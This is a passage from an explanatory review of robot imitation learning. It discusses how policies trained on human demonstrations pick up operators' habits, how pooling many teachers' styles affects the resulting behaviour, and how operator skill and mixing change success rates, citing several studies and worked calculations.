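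Hands with several fingers leave more room for mannerisms. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026), operators steered a simulated five-fingered hand to put a mug in a box. The thumb and index finger were supposed to do most of the gripping, but the other three fingers moved 1.34 to 1.43 times as much. Most participants, including experts, moved the four fingers other than the thumb together. Three of the hand's six motors drive the middle, ring and little fingers, and cloning tries to match all six. A hand trained this way would probably copy the unnecessary finger movements, though the study did not test this.

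The robot that Myers and colleagues trained on their pooled recordings used several grasping poses when it split the egg. This is consistent with the robot having copied several users' grips, but the researchers did not trace the poses to particular people, so some could also be blends of different users' grips.

A route is in one respect easier to copy than a grip, because every recording includes the arm's position. *Demonstration-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning of Control Policies for Dexterous Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) gives an older example, a robot hand that learned gestures such as a hand clap by trial and error, with an extra reward for resembling a recorded human movement. The policy trained with this reward made a characteristic motion just before the clap. It also moved jerkily when it started from a pose far from the recorded path, so it did not reliably keep the human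 manner outside the region the person had demonstrated.

There is the least evidence on whether robots copy a teacher's order of steps. To keep to an order, a policy has to track which steps it has already done, and often it can only infer this from how things look. That works when each step leaves a visible change, such as an open lid. In *Hybrid Imitation Learning*, van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues (2025) tested a real robot on an unscrewing task that takes several turns, where images alone do not show how much of the task is done. An ordinary policy succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 67% for a policy that could trigger a ready-made unscrewing routine, as the operator had done during the demonstrations.

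A policy without a long memory could fail to copy a habit that leaves no visible trace. Suppose a café worker always wipes the counter before pouring, even when it is clean. A clean counter looks the same before and after wiping, so the robot could skip the wipe or repeat it. If the worker always sets out the mug before switching on the machine, the robot is more likely to copy that order, because the mug stays in view.

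### What never reaches the robot

In Mifeng's block test, a robot could not learn a movement caused by something outside its camera view. It also cannot learn movements that depend on what an operator hears, remembers or has been told. If an operator starts pouring when the coffee maker clicks and the robot has no microphone, the robot may learn roughly how long to wait but not to wait for the click, so it will wait just as long with a faster machine.

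Sometimes the camera captures the cue, but the policy receives it in a form that is hard to use. Yamaguchi and colleagues examined this with PointHand, a teleoperation interface that can show the operator the robot hand as a set of points. They divided 18 novices into three groups of six. One group saw the robot hand in its real shape. Another saw only 11 coloured points at the fingertips and joints, which left the mug in clearer view. The third saw the same points, but only the five on the thumb and index finger were coloured, and the rest were grey. The coloured points also brightened when they came close to the mug.

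The third group found the task easiest, producing 441 successful demonstrations in 600 attempts, compared with 320 for the group that saw the real hand. The researchers then trained two versions of the policies on 100 successful demonstrations at a time from each group. One version received a three-dimensional scan of the scene and the hand's joint readings. The other received the positions of the 11 hand points and two points on the mug.

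The third group's demonstrations produced the weakest policies of the three groups when the policies received the scan, with a 46.3% success rate within 20 seconds, but the strongest when they received the points, at 57.3%. This is probably because these operators guided their movements by the relation between two fingertips and the mug. A policy that receives those positions directly can connect each movement to its cause, while one that receives a scan has to work them out and may treat well-aimed adjustments as random variation.

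That explanation is uncertain, because the two versions of the policy also differed in network design, and the third group led the next by only one percentage point at the 20-second limit. The group that saw all 11 points in colour gained nothing from the switch, although its members also saw the points that the policy received. So it isn't enough for operator and robot to share cues. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured success, not style, but it seems reasonable to conclude that a robot can copy a habit that depends on a cue only to the extent that it can use that cue.

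The embodiment gap between a person and a robot also limits copying. Myers and colleagues note that, because of this gap, recordings from handheld grippers and gloves usually need substantial processing, including smoothing and "time warping" (stretching and compressing the motion in time). This processing could remove much of a person's tempo before training begins. It matters less in teleoperation, where the recording already consists of movements the robot made.

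*X-Diffusion* (2025) measures how much of a human movement a robot can use. It trains a classifier to distinguish human actions from robot actions, then adds increasing amounts of random noise to each human movement until the classifier gives at least even odds that a robot made it. A movement that depends on human fingers needs much more noise than one a robot could nearly make. Noise generally obscures fine detail before overall direction, so a robot can copy a person's broad route to a mug without copying their particular way of curling their fingers around the handle.

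### Copying the wrong cue

A robot can also copy a habit but attach it to the wrong trigger. Researchers call this causal confusion. The policy relies on something that accompanied the teacher's action but didn't cause it. *GABRIL* (2025) credits de Haan and colleagues (2019) with drawing attention to the problem in imitation learning. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the standard example, a car whose recordings include the dashboard. When the driver brakes for a hazard, a brake light on the dashboard comes on and stays on until the driver stops braking. A policy can predict most of the recorded braking by learning to brake whenever the light is already on. It would then do badly on the road, because the light never comes on until something else has made the car brake.

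The light is a by-product of the driver's own behaviour, and robot arms produce plenty of by-products too. If an operator's free hand always rests on the counter by the time the mug is full, a policy may learn to put the pot back when that hand is on the counter. This rule would work perfectly in the recordings, so the robot would look like a faithful copy until someone moved the mug or used the free hand for something else. The arm's recent movement is another by-product. If an arm that is still usually stays still in the next moment, a policy may learn to keep it still for that reason alone, which could partly explain why Guo and colleagues' policies paused so much.

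This complicates the lesson of the PointHand study. A policy that receives too little information misses the teacher's real cues, but every extra camera or sensor gives it more false ones to pick up. Later work tries to keep the policy from relying on these false cues. *GABRIL* uses records of the human's gaze to train the policy to attend to the same parts of the image. An earlier method, OREO, hides whole objects at random during training so that the policy does not rely too heavily on any one of them, and it works better when combined with GABRIL. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) trains the policy to identify which observations matter for the task, and reports better results in new settings than the standard ACT policy.

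These methods have limits. The last one reduces each image to 153,600 numbers and cannot check every combination that might be relevant. Gaze helps only if people look at what guides them, and practised operators may do some things without looking. The main limit is that the methods are designed to make a robot succeed in unfamiliar settings, not to remove its teacher's habits. An operator's preference for the left side of the mug is a real cause of the recorded movement, so a policy that identified every cause correctly would still swing left.

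### How a copied style looks to other people

A habit that doesn't affect the task can still matter to people near the robot. In *Style by Demonstration for Interactive Robot Motion* (2012), Allen, Young and colleagues argued that people infer character from the speed, path and texture of movement. A robot that lunges to shake someone's hand would probably seem hostile, and one that reaches out slowly might seem polite. Picking up a ball can look aggressive or hesitant, even though the ball ends up in the same place.

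The handshake is an illustration, not an experimental finding, but other work supports the same point. Allen's group cites studies in which a rescue robot's way of moving affected victims' emotional state and a vacuum cleaner's movements suggested a personality. In the 2019 study of hand gestures, 116 people watched pairs of videos and generally judged the movements trained with the human-likeness reward to be more natural, even when the motion was visibly uneven. Some human mannerisms in a robot may therefore be welcome.

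It is less clear whose mannerism the robot should have, since Allen's group expected tastes to vary widely between cultures and individuals. Commercial recording also influences how trainers move. The Beijing studio that ranked its workers on large screens gave them a reason to move as fast as the checks allowed. If robots pick up tempo as readily as Guo and colleagues' results suggest, a robot trained there could move at the same pace in a hospital ward, where a patient might take it for impatience.

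### The missing test

Average times and pause rates show that some traits pass from teacher to robot, but not whether a robot copies enough of one person's manner for its teacher to be identifiable. A direct test would train a separate policy on each operator's demonstrations, run each policy on the same task from the same starting positions, and test whether a classifier can identify the operator from the robot's movements alone. No published study seems to have done this.

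Robomimic already has suitable data from six operators, so guessing would be right one time in six. The classifier should learn from the human demonstrations and then be tested on the robots' runs, so that it has to recognise the person and not a quirk of a particular network. Several policies per operator would be necessary for the same reason, because two networks trained on identical data can move differently. The comparison should also leave out failed attempts, or the classifier might simply sort the operators by skill.

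Speed would need separate treatment. Judging by the median times that Guo and colleagues report, run time alone would probably be enough to distinguish a policy trained on the fastest operator from one trained on either of the Worse pair. It would be very unlikely to distinguish the Worse pair from each other, because their medians are 18.5 and 18.8 seconds. If the researchers stretched all the runs to the same length and the classifier still identified the right operator, that would be good evidence that the robot had also copied the operator's route or grip. A failure would be harder to interpret, because robots may differ from people in some general way that causes errors in a classifier trained on people. The researchers would therefore also have to train the classifier on some of the robots' runs and test it on policies from other training runs.

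Privacy research comes closest to testing whether a robot's behaviour can identify its teacher. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots built on large pretrained models, describes a surgical model that stores a set of numbers for each surgeon it is adapted to. Those numbers reveal enough about style and skill to identify the surgeon. But the designers meant them to hold personal information, and the identification relies on the model's internals, not on how the robot moves. The survey also describes work in which anyone who can run a personalised policy can infer its user's preferences from the robot's behaviour. That is closer to the missing test, although it does not identify the user.

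*Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines whether an outsider can tell that a particular recording was in a policy's training data. According to *SoK*, such attacks can work on this type of model, partly by using how the motion unfolds over time. A policy can therefore retain traces of individual recordings, which makes it more plausible that it also retains traces of the people who made them.

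At least one recent experiment had most of what is needed to test whether a robot copies its teacher's habits. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different amounts of experience each trained a real robot arm to hang up a mug, stepping in to correct it over three rounds of 25 attempts. The share of intervention fell for all three, most steeply for the operator who had intervened most at the start (from 34.6% to 19.9%). Comparing how the arm moved at the end of each operator's training would have been a small version of that test.

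## What happens to different habits when demonstrations are pooled

Companies that record demonstrations on a large scale combine the work of many operators in one training set. This doesn't necessarily cancel out individual habits. If one operator swings the coffee pot to the left of the mug and another to the right, the robot may still learn one or both habits.

When two operators with different habits supply the demonstrations, the result depends on the kind of policy. Some policies blend the two habits into a movement that neither operator made. Others are designed to choose between the habits at random, using each as often as it appears in the demonstrations, but in experiments they have often settled on one. A policy that receives a label for the intended style can reproduce either habit.

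### Averaging

Let −1 stand for passing an obstacle on the left and +1 for passing it on the right, and suppose that 60% of the demonstrations go left and 40% go right. A policy trained with squared error makes a single prediction x, and its average error is

0.6(x + 1)² + 0.4(x − 1)² = x² + 0.4x + 1.

The squared error is smallest at x = −0.2, a path slightly left of centre that no teacher took. If the obstacle reaches from −0.5 to 0.5, the robot hits it. If the engineer scores predictions by plain distance instead of squared distance, the best prediction is the median, −1, so the robot always goes left and the minority's habit disappears.

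*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested averaging on four simulated navigation tasks with 2 to 16 valid routes. The policies saw one image at the start and had to output the whole path. A policy that made a single prediction failed every time on all four tasks. A similar policy also failed every time on a real surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways.

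Averaging does less damage when the robot can correct itself along the way. In *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors*, Petitbois, Portelas and colleagues (2025) trained policies to move a robot arm past six obstacles, using four demonstrations of each of 24 routes. To measure how well a policy reproduced this mix, they compared each route's share of the demonstrations with its share of the robot's runs, then added up the absolute differences. The total is 0 for a perfect match and 2 for no overlap. Plain behaviour cloning reached the finish line every time but scored 1.917, which is what a policy would score if it always took the same route.

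The policy probably avoided a crash because it chose a new movement at every step. An averaged first movement takes the arm slightly to one side, and most recordings that pass through that spot stay on that side. The other 23 routes had apparently disappeared, but a company that checked only the success rate would have seen a perfect result.

Blending also works reasonably well for pace, since a speed between two others is usually safe. But when two operators give the same number of demonstrations, the slower one has more influence on the blend. Suppose one operator moves the pot at ten centimetres a second and another at four, and each demonstrates the same ten-centimetre stretch once. At ten steps a second, the fast operator contributes 10 pairs and the slow one 25, so the average over all 35 pairs is 5.7 centimetres a second, not 7. If the policy also receives the arm's recent speed, it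 may instead continue at whichever pace it started with. Clashing speeds can also hurt performance, and *Improving Robotic Imitation Learning via Trajectory Standardization* (2026) reports better results from evening them out before training.

### Sampling

A policy can avoid averaging the demonstrated movements by learning how likely each one is. A mixture policy outputs several bell curves with a weight for each. In the obstacle example, it could put a curve with weight 0.6 at −1 and another with weight 0.4 at +1. A diffusion policy instead learns to remove random noise that software adds to recorded movements during training. When the robot runs, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it in stages until a movement remains. Different starting noise can lead to different movements, so an ideal diffusion policy would go left in 60% of runs.

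Real diffusion policies often favor one habit even when their training data contains two in equal amounts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this with the T-shaped block task in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026). They started with the block upside down, so that turning it clockwise or counterclockwise worked equally well, and balanced the two directions in every training batch. They then trained ten policies and ran each one 50 times from the same start. On average, 97.6% of a policy's runs went in its preferred direction, and eight of the ten policies never used the other one. The preferred direction varied between policies, so it came from chance events in training, not the shape of the task.

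The same thing happened on a real humanoid robot. Operators gave 80 demonstrations of putting a banana on a plate and 80 of putting a can in a bin, half with each hand. In every test, the trained robot used the same hand throughout a task. In two simulated tasks with four equally common options, one option never appeared.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the stage when movements are still partly covered in noise. A clockwise push and a counterclockwise one can then look alike, and the best guess is their average. As the noise decreases, the policy should move from this average to one of the two directions. An ideal noise remover, which the researchers built directly from the demonstrations, did this and chose each direction about equally often. The trained networks responded only 5.6% as strongly as the ideal one to the differences between the two directions, so a slight imbalance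 from training could send nearly every run in the same direction.

Their remedy pairs each recorded movement with similar noise during training, so that different regions of noise come to represent different options. On the block task, the less common direction rose from 2.4% to 35% of runs. The humanoid came to use both hands equally, but its success rate fell from 75% to 60% with the banana and from 100% to 90% with the can. These drops amount to only a few attempts, but they suggest why a developer might not use the remedy, since a robot with one reliable method may look better in tests than a robot with two.

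These experiments deliberately used balanced data, so they don't show whether a 60% majority would usually win. Other diffusion policies have kept more variety. Petitbois and colleagues trained three to push a box from either the inside or the outside, with 500 demonstrations of each option. The policies' mismatch scores correspond to splits between the two options of about 65/35 to 74/26.

One difference is that the box started in many positions, whereas Zhang's group tested each policy from a fixed start. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Each recorded situation comes with only one action, and a diffusion policy trained on a dataset of ordinary size nearly memorises these pairs. It therefore often sticks to one option in each situation, even if it uses different options in different situations.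 A robot trained this way could look varied over a day's work and still swing the pot left every time the mug is in a particular spot.

Having many options creates another problem, which is that the robot may move in a way that falls between them. A diffusion policy turns noise into movements. If it is smooth, meaning that small changes in the noise have only small effects, then some noise values between those that produce two options will produce a movement between the two. Datres and colleagues prove that a smooth policy of this kind can choose only a limited number of widely separated options in a substantial share of runs each. In their navigation tasks, a policy from the same family succeeded in at least 99% of runs with two or four routes, but in only 47% and 41% on the two tasks with 16 routes. It had learned nearly all of the 16 routes, but many of its paths fell between them.

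Standard tests show little of this. Datres and colleagues estimated that five common simulation benchmarks average between 1.005 and 1.23 distinct options per situation. Even the T-shaped block data scored close to 1, presumably because the choice of direction arises only at certain moments. In the tissue-grasping task, which did offer a choice, one policy used only one of the two grasps and still succeeded 85% of the time.

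### Choosing among candidates

In *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that several actions may suit the same situation, partly because operators have different preferences. Their network proposes several movements at once and predicts how far each would be from the operator's, and the robot carries out the one predicted to be closest. Each training step adjusts only the proposal closest to the recorded movement, so the proposals can specialise instead of drifting towards an average.

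Researchers trained a humanoid on 100 demonstrations of loading a plate into a dishwasher. It inserted the plate in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 5 each for a diffusion policy and plain cloning. It never succeeded when the researchers averaged the proposals, and it succeeded 3 times in 10 when they picked one at random. With so few attempts, the comparison with diffusion is uncertain, but the result for averaging is hard to dismiss as chance.

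This method keeps different movements available, but it doesn't separate them by teacher. The proposals specialised in parts of the task, with one dominating during grasping and another during reaching and handover. The scoring also favours the majority. Suppose one proposal has settled on −1 (left) and another on +1 (right) in the obstacle example. The left proposal has an average squared error of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and the right one has 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. A robot with accurate scores would therefore go left every time, even though the network could still produce the minority's route.

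### Single steps and whole routines

Even a perfect sampler may fail to reproduce anyone's way of working. Suppose that two teachers make coffee differently in five respects, such as which side they pour from and whether they set out the mug before switching on the machine. The first teacher gave 60% of the demonstrations and the second 40%. If the policy samples each choice afresh, the probability that a run follows one teacher throughout is

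0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.078 + 0.010 ≈ 0.088.

The other 91% of runs mix the two routines. The teachers used only two of the 32 possible combinations. Some of the other 30 may be clumsy, for example if the robot puts the mug where one teacher liked it and then pours from the side that suited the other.

A policy that always took the most common option would reproduce the first teacher's routine in every run and the second's in none. If training instead fixed each choice at random, as it did in Zhang's experiment, the robot would have a fixed routine of its own. With even odds on each choice, the probability that this routine matched one teacher's on all five choices would be 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%.

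Petitbois and colleagues describe this as the difference between matching the variety of single actions and matching the variety of whole runs. A policy can match the variety of whole runs if its inputs show which choices it made earlier. For example, every recording with the mug where the first teacher puts it continues in the first teacher's way, so a policy that sees the mug there can do the same. An ideal sampler would then make one random choice at the start and follow it through, giving the first teacher's full routine in 60% of runs and the second teacher's in 40%.

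Real people are less regular, but a few clues may be enough to tell them apart. If two teachers give equal numbers of demonstrations and each keeps to their own way 90% of the time, one visible choice identifies the teacher with 90% probability. Two choices that point to the same teacher raise this to almost 99%.

Petitbois's group built a maze to test this kind of consistency. The demonstrations followed two routes that met in the centre and then separated, and each entrance always led to the same exit. A policy that retained no information about its entrance would pair entrances and exits at random and score about 1.0 on the group's measure of mismatch. Two diffusion policies scored 0.10 and 0.14, so they must have used some cue that lasted past the centre. A third averaged 0.64.

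History restores consistency only if it includes the earlier choice or if that choice left a visible trace. Predicting a short run of movements at once keeps a policy consistent for that run, but not from one stage of the task to the next. Guo and colleagues cleared their policies' memory every half second, far too often to link the stages of making coffee. A longer memory has drawbacks too. Petitbois and colleagues note that some networks slow down as the history grows, while others lose the early part. A longer history also contains more by-products of the teacher's behaviour, which the policy could learn to treat as causes.

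### Keeping styles apart

Another solution is to give the policy a label z for the style it should follow, so that πθ(a | s) becomes πθ(a | s, z). During training, the label comes from the demonstration. After training, a company could set the label to select a style for a particular user. In the coffee example, a policy given the first teacher's label would have only that teacher's choices to match, so it would not mix in steps from another teacher's routine.

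The simplest label is the operator's identity, which a company can add if it has kept records of who made each demonstration. But the same person may not always work in one style, and could be quick in the morning and slow in the afternoon. Most experiments on style have used other labels.

Zhan, Tseng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Calibratable Policies using Programmatic Style-Consistency*, wrote short programs that label movements by style, for example as slow, medium or fast. They trained a policy on the tracked movements of professional basketball players, giving it a label and penalising it if the path it generated would have been labelled differently. With three classes per style, the generated paths had the requested style 81% to 97% of the time, depending on the style, compared with 61% to 83% for the same type of model without the penalty. With five styles of four classes each,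 there were 1,024 possible combinations, and the policy matched all five styles 55% of the time, compared with 21% for the best alternative. These results are for points moving on a court rather than robot arms handling objects.

Styles usually differ in only part of a task. A driver who overtakes on the left may otherwise drive like one who overtakes on the right. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Policies Recovering via Pointwise Mutual Information Weighted Imitation Learning*, therefore give each recorded action the weight

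p(z | s, a) / p(z).

The numerator is the probability of the style given the situation and action, and the denominator is how common the style is overall. If two operators contribute equally and reach for the pot the same way, the weight is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. If only one of them swings to the left, that swing gets a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2. The policy therefore concentrates on what distinguishes a style while learning the shared parts from everyone. If the styles don't differ at all, the method reduces to plain cloning.

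On basketball data, this policy produced the requested destination 90% to 93% of the time and the requested path curvature 79% to 82% of the time. On the same tests, separate policies for each style succeeded 66% to 84% of the time, and two methods that inferred the styles without labels succeeded 49% to 81% of the time. A further test on video games shows that styles can differ in skill. In Space Invaders, the policy averaged 271 points when given the label for frequent firing and 95 when given the label for infrequent firing, compared with 208 for plain cloning.

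A program can label demonstrations only by what its programmer thought to measure. Petitbois and colleagues instead gave each demonstration its own list of ten numbers, learned during training. When the policy is given one of these lists, it follows that demonstration's routine. This method reproduced the mix of 24 routes better than any other they tested, with a mismatch of 0.265, compared with 0.531 for the best diffusion policy. When they made the mix uneven, as real pools usually are, the mismatch rose to 1.02, which was still the best result.

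The method also follows individual recordings closely. It succeeded in 55% of attempts to push the box, compared with 91% for the most successful diffusion policy. In one maze, small random changes to the starting point reduced its success rate from 100% to 45%. A variant that shares information between similar demonstrations was more robust, succeeding 81% of the time with the box and 68% in the altered maze. A robot may therefore be able to replay one teacher's routine without having learned a habit that works when positions change.

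*Imitation Learning with Additional Constraints on Motion Style using Parametric Bias* (Kawaharazuka, Kawamura and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar technique, parametric bias, which dates from robotics research of the early 2000s. A parametric bias is a small set of learned numbers that stays the same throughout a demonstration but differs between demonstrations. According to the paper, ordinary imitation tends to settle on an average style. With parametric bias, an engineer can freeze the rest of the network after training and adjust only these numbers, for instance to make the motion as fast as possible.

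The researchers trained a two-armed robot, PR2, on 42 demonstrations of opening a box, all by one person. By adjusting the bias, they could make it work faster or more slowly. A second robot, which has artificial muscles, learned to close a box from 40 demonstrations. They could speed it up too, but its muscle tension hardly changed. They think this is because the demonstrations varied a lot in speed and little in tension. The method can't go beyond the range the teachers showed, so a customer who wants a gentler pour than any operator demonstrated would need new recordings. PR2 learned a range of speeds from one person, which also confirms that a learned style need not correspond to a particular teacher.

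Other policies learn a hidden code for each movement, but they can still lose the differences between teachers. During training, one part of the network compresses the recorded movement into the code, and another part reconstructs the movement from the code and the situation. When the robot works alone, it has no recorded movement to compress, so it draws a code from a standard range. Training therefore penalises codes for straying from that range. Datres and colleagues prove that a code can carry at most C/β of information about the action, where β is the strength of the penalty and C is a constant. Reliably reproducing K equally common options requires at least log K of information, so a strong enough penalty makes this impossible. They conclude that the usual setting of ACT, the popular single-task policy, is likely to produce a robot that uses only one option.

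### Which habits survive

Averaging demonstrations from many operators cancels out only the habits that differ between them. Suppose that an awkward controller makes every operator swing the pot three centimetres too far to the left, and that personal differences add a typical deviation of two centimetres either way. Averaging over 100 operators shrinks the personal deviations to about 2/√100 = 0.2 centimetres but leaves the shared three-centimetre error. Sampling and style labels would not remove this error either, because every recording contains it.

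Many of the habits that Fang and colleagues recorded, such as moving the arm in only one way at a time, are of this kind. Pooling the recordings of all 40 passers-by would give a robot more examples of these habits rather than cancel them out. Employers can also create shared habits, as with the towel folders who follow a fixed list of hand movements. A robot trained on a thousand such workers would probably have a very recognisable style that came from whoever wrote the list.

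Differences in pace or the width of a swing are the most likely to blend into a compromise, at least in a policy that makes a single prediction. Habits that can't blend, such as going left or right, survive as separate options if they are common enough and the policy preserves them. The experiments by Zhang's group suggest that even a habit in half the recordings can vanish, so one that appears in 1% is unlikely to survive without a label. The same processes would apply to movements that reflect teachers' conflicting judgements, regardless of which teacher had the better reason.

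A rare habit is more likely to survive pooling when no one else's recordings cover the same situation. If only one person in the pool ever poured from a glass jug, the policy has no other method to blend with theirs or use instead. Recordings of other people handling metal pots may contribute something, but that person's recordings will probably have a large influence on how the robot handles the jug. This could matter for data that gig workers film in their own homes. A pool with thousands of contributors may include only one or two for a particular kitchen or tool, and a robot that encounters something similar may behave much as if it had only had one teacher.

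## Whether more teachers make a more capable robot

A company deciding how many operators to hire may care more about how often its robot finishes the job than about whose habits it picks up. In most single-task experiments, robots succeed more often when they learn from a few skilled, consistent teachers. If the number of demonstrations stays the same, drawing them from more people tends to lower the robot's success rate. Adding other people's demonstrations to an existing set often raises the success rate, but can also lower it. Results from large collections suggest that demonstrations from more people and places help, but they rarely separate the effects of the two.

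### Early results

One of the best-known comparisons comes from robomimic in 2021. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) recounts that 300 demonstrations from robomimic's six operators produced less successful policies than 200 from one experienced operator.

However, the six operators were also less skilled on average than the single operator. Robomimic's published results for smaller sets, which Guo and colleagues reprint, help separate the effect of skill from the effect of the number of operators. On the Square task, 90 demonstrations from the experienced operator gave a success rate of 67.3%. The same number from the two Better operators gave 66.0%, and from the two Worse operators 39.3%. Skill made much more difference than the number of operators in these figures, so the original result may be due more to the operators' inexperience than to their number.

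Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, tested how adding a new person's demonstrations to an existing dataset affects a robot's performance. They trained a policy for the Square task on 50 demonstrations from an experienced operator, and it succeeded 38.7% of the time. They then added a second batch from one of four operators and trained again. When the second batch came from the same person as the first, success rose to 54.3%. With the other three operators, it was 40.3%, 37.3% and 27.3%, so only one of them improved on the original result, and only slightly.

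Adding demonstrations from a second person can improve a robot's performance or worsen it. In another simulated task, the robot had to open a drawer and put a hammer inside. A policy trained on 25 demonstrations succeeded 24.7% of the time. Adding five demonstrations from one new operator raised this to 38.0%, while adding five from a different new operator cut it to 4.0%.

Gandhi and colleagues attribute the damage to conflicts in situations that the first teacher had already covered. On a task with a round nut, for example, one person reached across and then down, while another reached down and then across. The retrained policy may follow the first person for most of the movement and the second for a small part, and then miss the nut. Their main policies were also trained with squared error, which tends to average conflicting actions. On the hammer task, one operator's demonstrations had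 cut success from 24.7% to 8.0%. With a network that had memory, adding the same operator's demonstrations did no damage, and success went from 43.3% to 48.0%. Another operator's demonstrations still cut it to 8.7%. Whether two teachers clash seems to depend partly on the policy that learns from them.

The group turned this explanation into a score for each new pair of situation s and action a:

M = 1 − min[(π(s) − a)² / λ, 1] if u(s) < η, and M = 1 otherwise.

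Here π(s) is the movement that the original policy predicts, and u(s) measures how much five separately trained copies of that policy disagree. The thresholds λ and η set how far a new movement may differ from the prediction and how much the copies may disagree. In a familiar situation, where the copies agree, a new movement scores well only if it is close to the original policy's prediction, while in an unfamiliar one any movement gets the highest score. Filtering the least helpful operator's Square demonstrations by this score raised success from 27.3% to 37.3%, almost back to the original policy's rate.

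They also used the score to coach people. A real robot arm had to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate, and the original teacher always tilted the pan forward. A policy trained on 15 of that teacher's demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time. When four other people each added five demonstrations without guidance, success fell to an average of 30%. At least one of the four had tilted the pan sideways. After the same people saw the original style and received feedback on their attempts, their new demonstrations raised success to 85%.

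Everyone did the unguided session first, so practice probably accounts for some of that improvement. In a simulated experiment that assigned 16 people to one condition or the other, the success rate was 15.7% with coaching and 9.6% without, a much smaller difference. A company can use this kind of coaching with several teachers, but the others are coached to work the way the first one does. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsuitable when people have real preferences, such as whether the milk or the cereal goes into the bowl first.

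### What a less skilled teacher's demonstrations are worth

Some teachers produce robots with higher success rates than others, but a company also needs to know how many demonstrations from one group it takes to match a given number from another. Guo and colleagues measured this by training 768 policies on Square, varying the number of demonstrations from 12 to 100 and the mix of Better and Worse operators. Each policy made 100 attempts of up to 200 seconds, so they could apply several time limits to the same attempts.

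For each group g, they fitted a line of the form

ln[p / (1 − p)] = c_g + β ln N,

where p is the success rate, N is the number of demonstrations, and c_g is a constant for the group. The slope β is the same for every group. Setting the success rates of the Better and Worse groups equal gives the number of Worse demonstrations that do the work of one Better demonstration:

k = exp[(c_Better − c_Worse) / β].

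The table gives the results, scaled so that an all-Better set scores 1. It also includes Can, a task in which the robot moves a can between bins.

| Time limit | Square, all Worse | Square, half Better and half Worse | Can, all Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 1.55 | 1.37 | 1.88 |
| 40 seconds | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.72 |
| 100 seconds | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.61 |
| 200 seconds | 1.08 | 1.18 | 1.58 |

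At robomimic's usual limit of 25 seconds, a team would need about 62 Worse demonstrations to match 40 Better ones on Square, but with a limit of 100 seconds it would need only 44 or 45. Much of the gap came from policies that had picked up their teachers' slow pace and ran out of time. Raising the limit from 25 to 100 seconds increased the success rate of policies trained on 100 Worse demonstrations from 35% to 52%, but that of policies trained on 100 Better ones only from 55% to 57%.

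Slowness still lowers output. Even with the 100-second limit, the all-Worse policies completed 26% fewer tasks in the same running time. This might not matter to someone whose robot tidies the kitchen overnight, but it would in a café with a queue. On Can, extra time closed only about a quarter of the gap, so the Worse operators' demonstrations had some other weakness there.

The labels are also a rough guide to who makes a good teacher. In the single-operator policies that Guo and colleagues trained, one Worse operator was slightly more useful than one Okay operator, though a gap that small may be due to chance. The two Worse operators differed widely. Matching an average Better operator would take 1.41 times as many demonstrations from one and 2.53 times as many from the other.

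The researchers also accounted for recording time when comparing costs. Worse demonstrations on Square are 1.93 times as long, so replacing one Better demonstration at the 25-second limit takes 1.55 × 1.93 ≈ 3 times as much recording time. The Worse operators are therefore cheaper only if they earn less than about a third of the Better operators' hourly pay, or about $10 an hour if the Better operators earn $30. At the 100-second limit, the threshold rises to 47% of the Better operators' pay. Neither threshold includes the cost of training operators, resetting the scene or throwing away failed attempts.

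### The cost of mixing teachers

Suppose a company records half its demonstrations with Better operators and half with Worse ones. If each demonstration kept the value it has in a set from its own group, the mixed set would have to be

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.55) ≈ 1.22

times as large as an all-Better set. The measured figure was 1.37, which is 13% higher (with a 95% interval of 6% to 21%). In other words, 100 mixed demonstrations do the work of about 73 Better ones instead of the expected 82.

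Late finishes can't explain the missing nine, because the extra shortfall was 13% to 14% at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds. With 100 demonstrations and a limit of 100 seconds, replacing half of the slow recordings with better ones lowered the success rate from 52% to 47%. With 24 demonstrations, the mixed and all-Worse policies were level.

Another possible explanation is that slow demonstrations dominate training. The Worse operators gave half the demonstrations but 66% of the training samples. Guo and colleagues tested this by retraining policies with equal weight on each demonstration. The extra penalty was 14%, compared with 15% under the usual method in the same experiment, so equal weighting did not solve the problem.

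Mixing also hurt performance when both teachers were good. Policies trained on 40 demonstrations from one Better operator succeeded more often than policies trained on 20 from each of the two. The average difference was 0.60 in log-odds, enough to raise a 20% success rate to 31%. This is a cleaner test of the number of teachers than robomimic's original comparison, because the same two people supplied the data for both sets of policies. The corresponding difference for the Worse pair was smaller and could be due to chance.

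Guo and colleagues' experiment gives better support for choosing good individual teachers than for matching personalities. They tested pairs of one Better and one Worse operator. Two pairs needed about 30% more demonstrations than predicted, and one needed about 15% fewer. Both pairs that needed more included the weaker of the two Worse operators, but the researchers had assumed the two were equally useful when they made the prediction. Once they accounted for how good each person was as a sole teacher, hardly any clear difference between the pairs remained.

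Novices' recordings can still be worth keeping. In all four tests where the researchers added Worse demonstrations to an equal number of Better ones, success went up. Adding 40 Worse demonstrations to 40 Better ones had the same effect as adding about 18 more Better ones. A company can therefore benefit from novices' recordings it already has, but paying for new ones is worthwhile only if novices earn less than 24% of the skilled wage. A larger team can also make up for its inconsistency by recording more. On the 25-second figures, a mixed team would match a skilled one if it recorded 37% more demonstrations.

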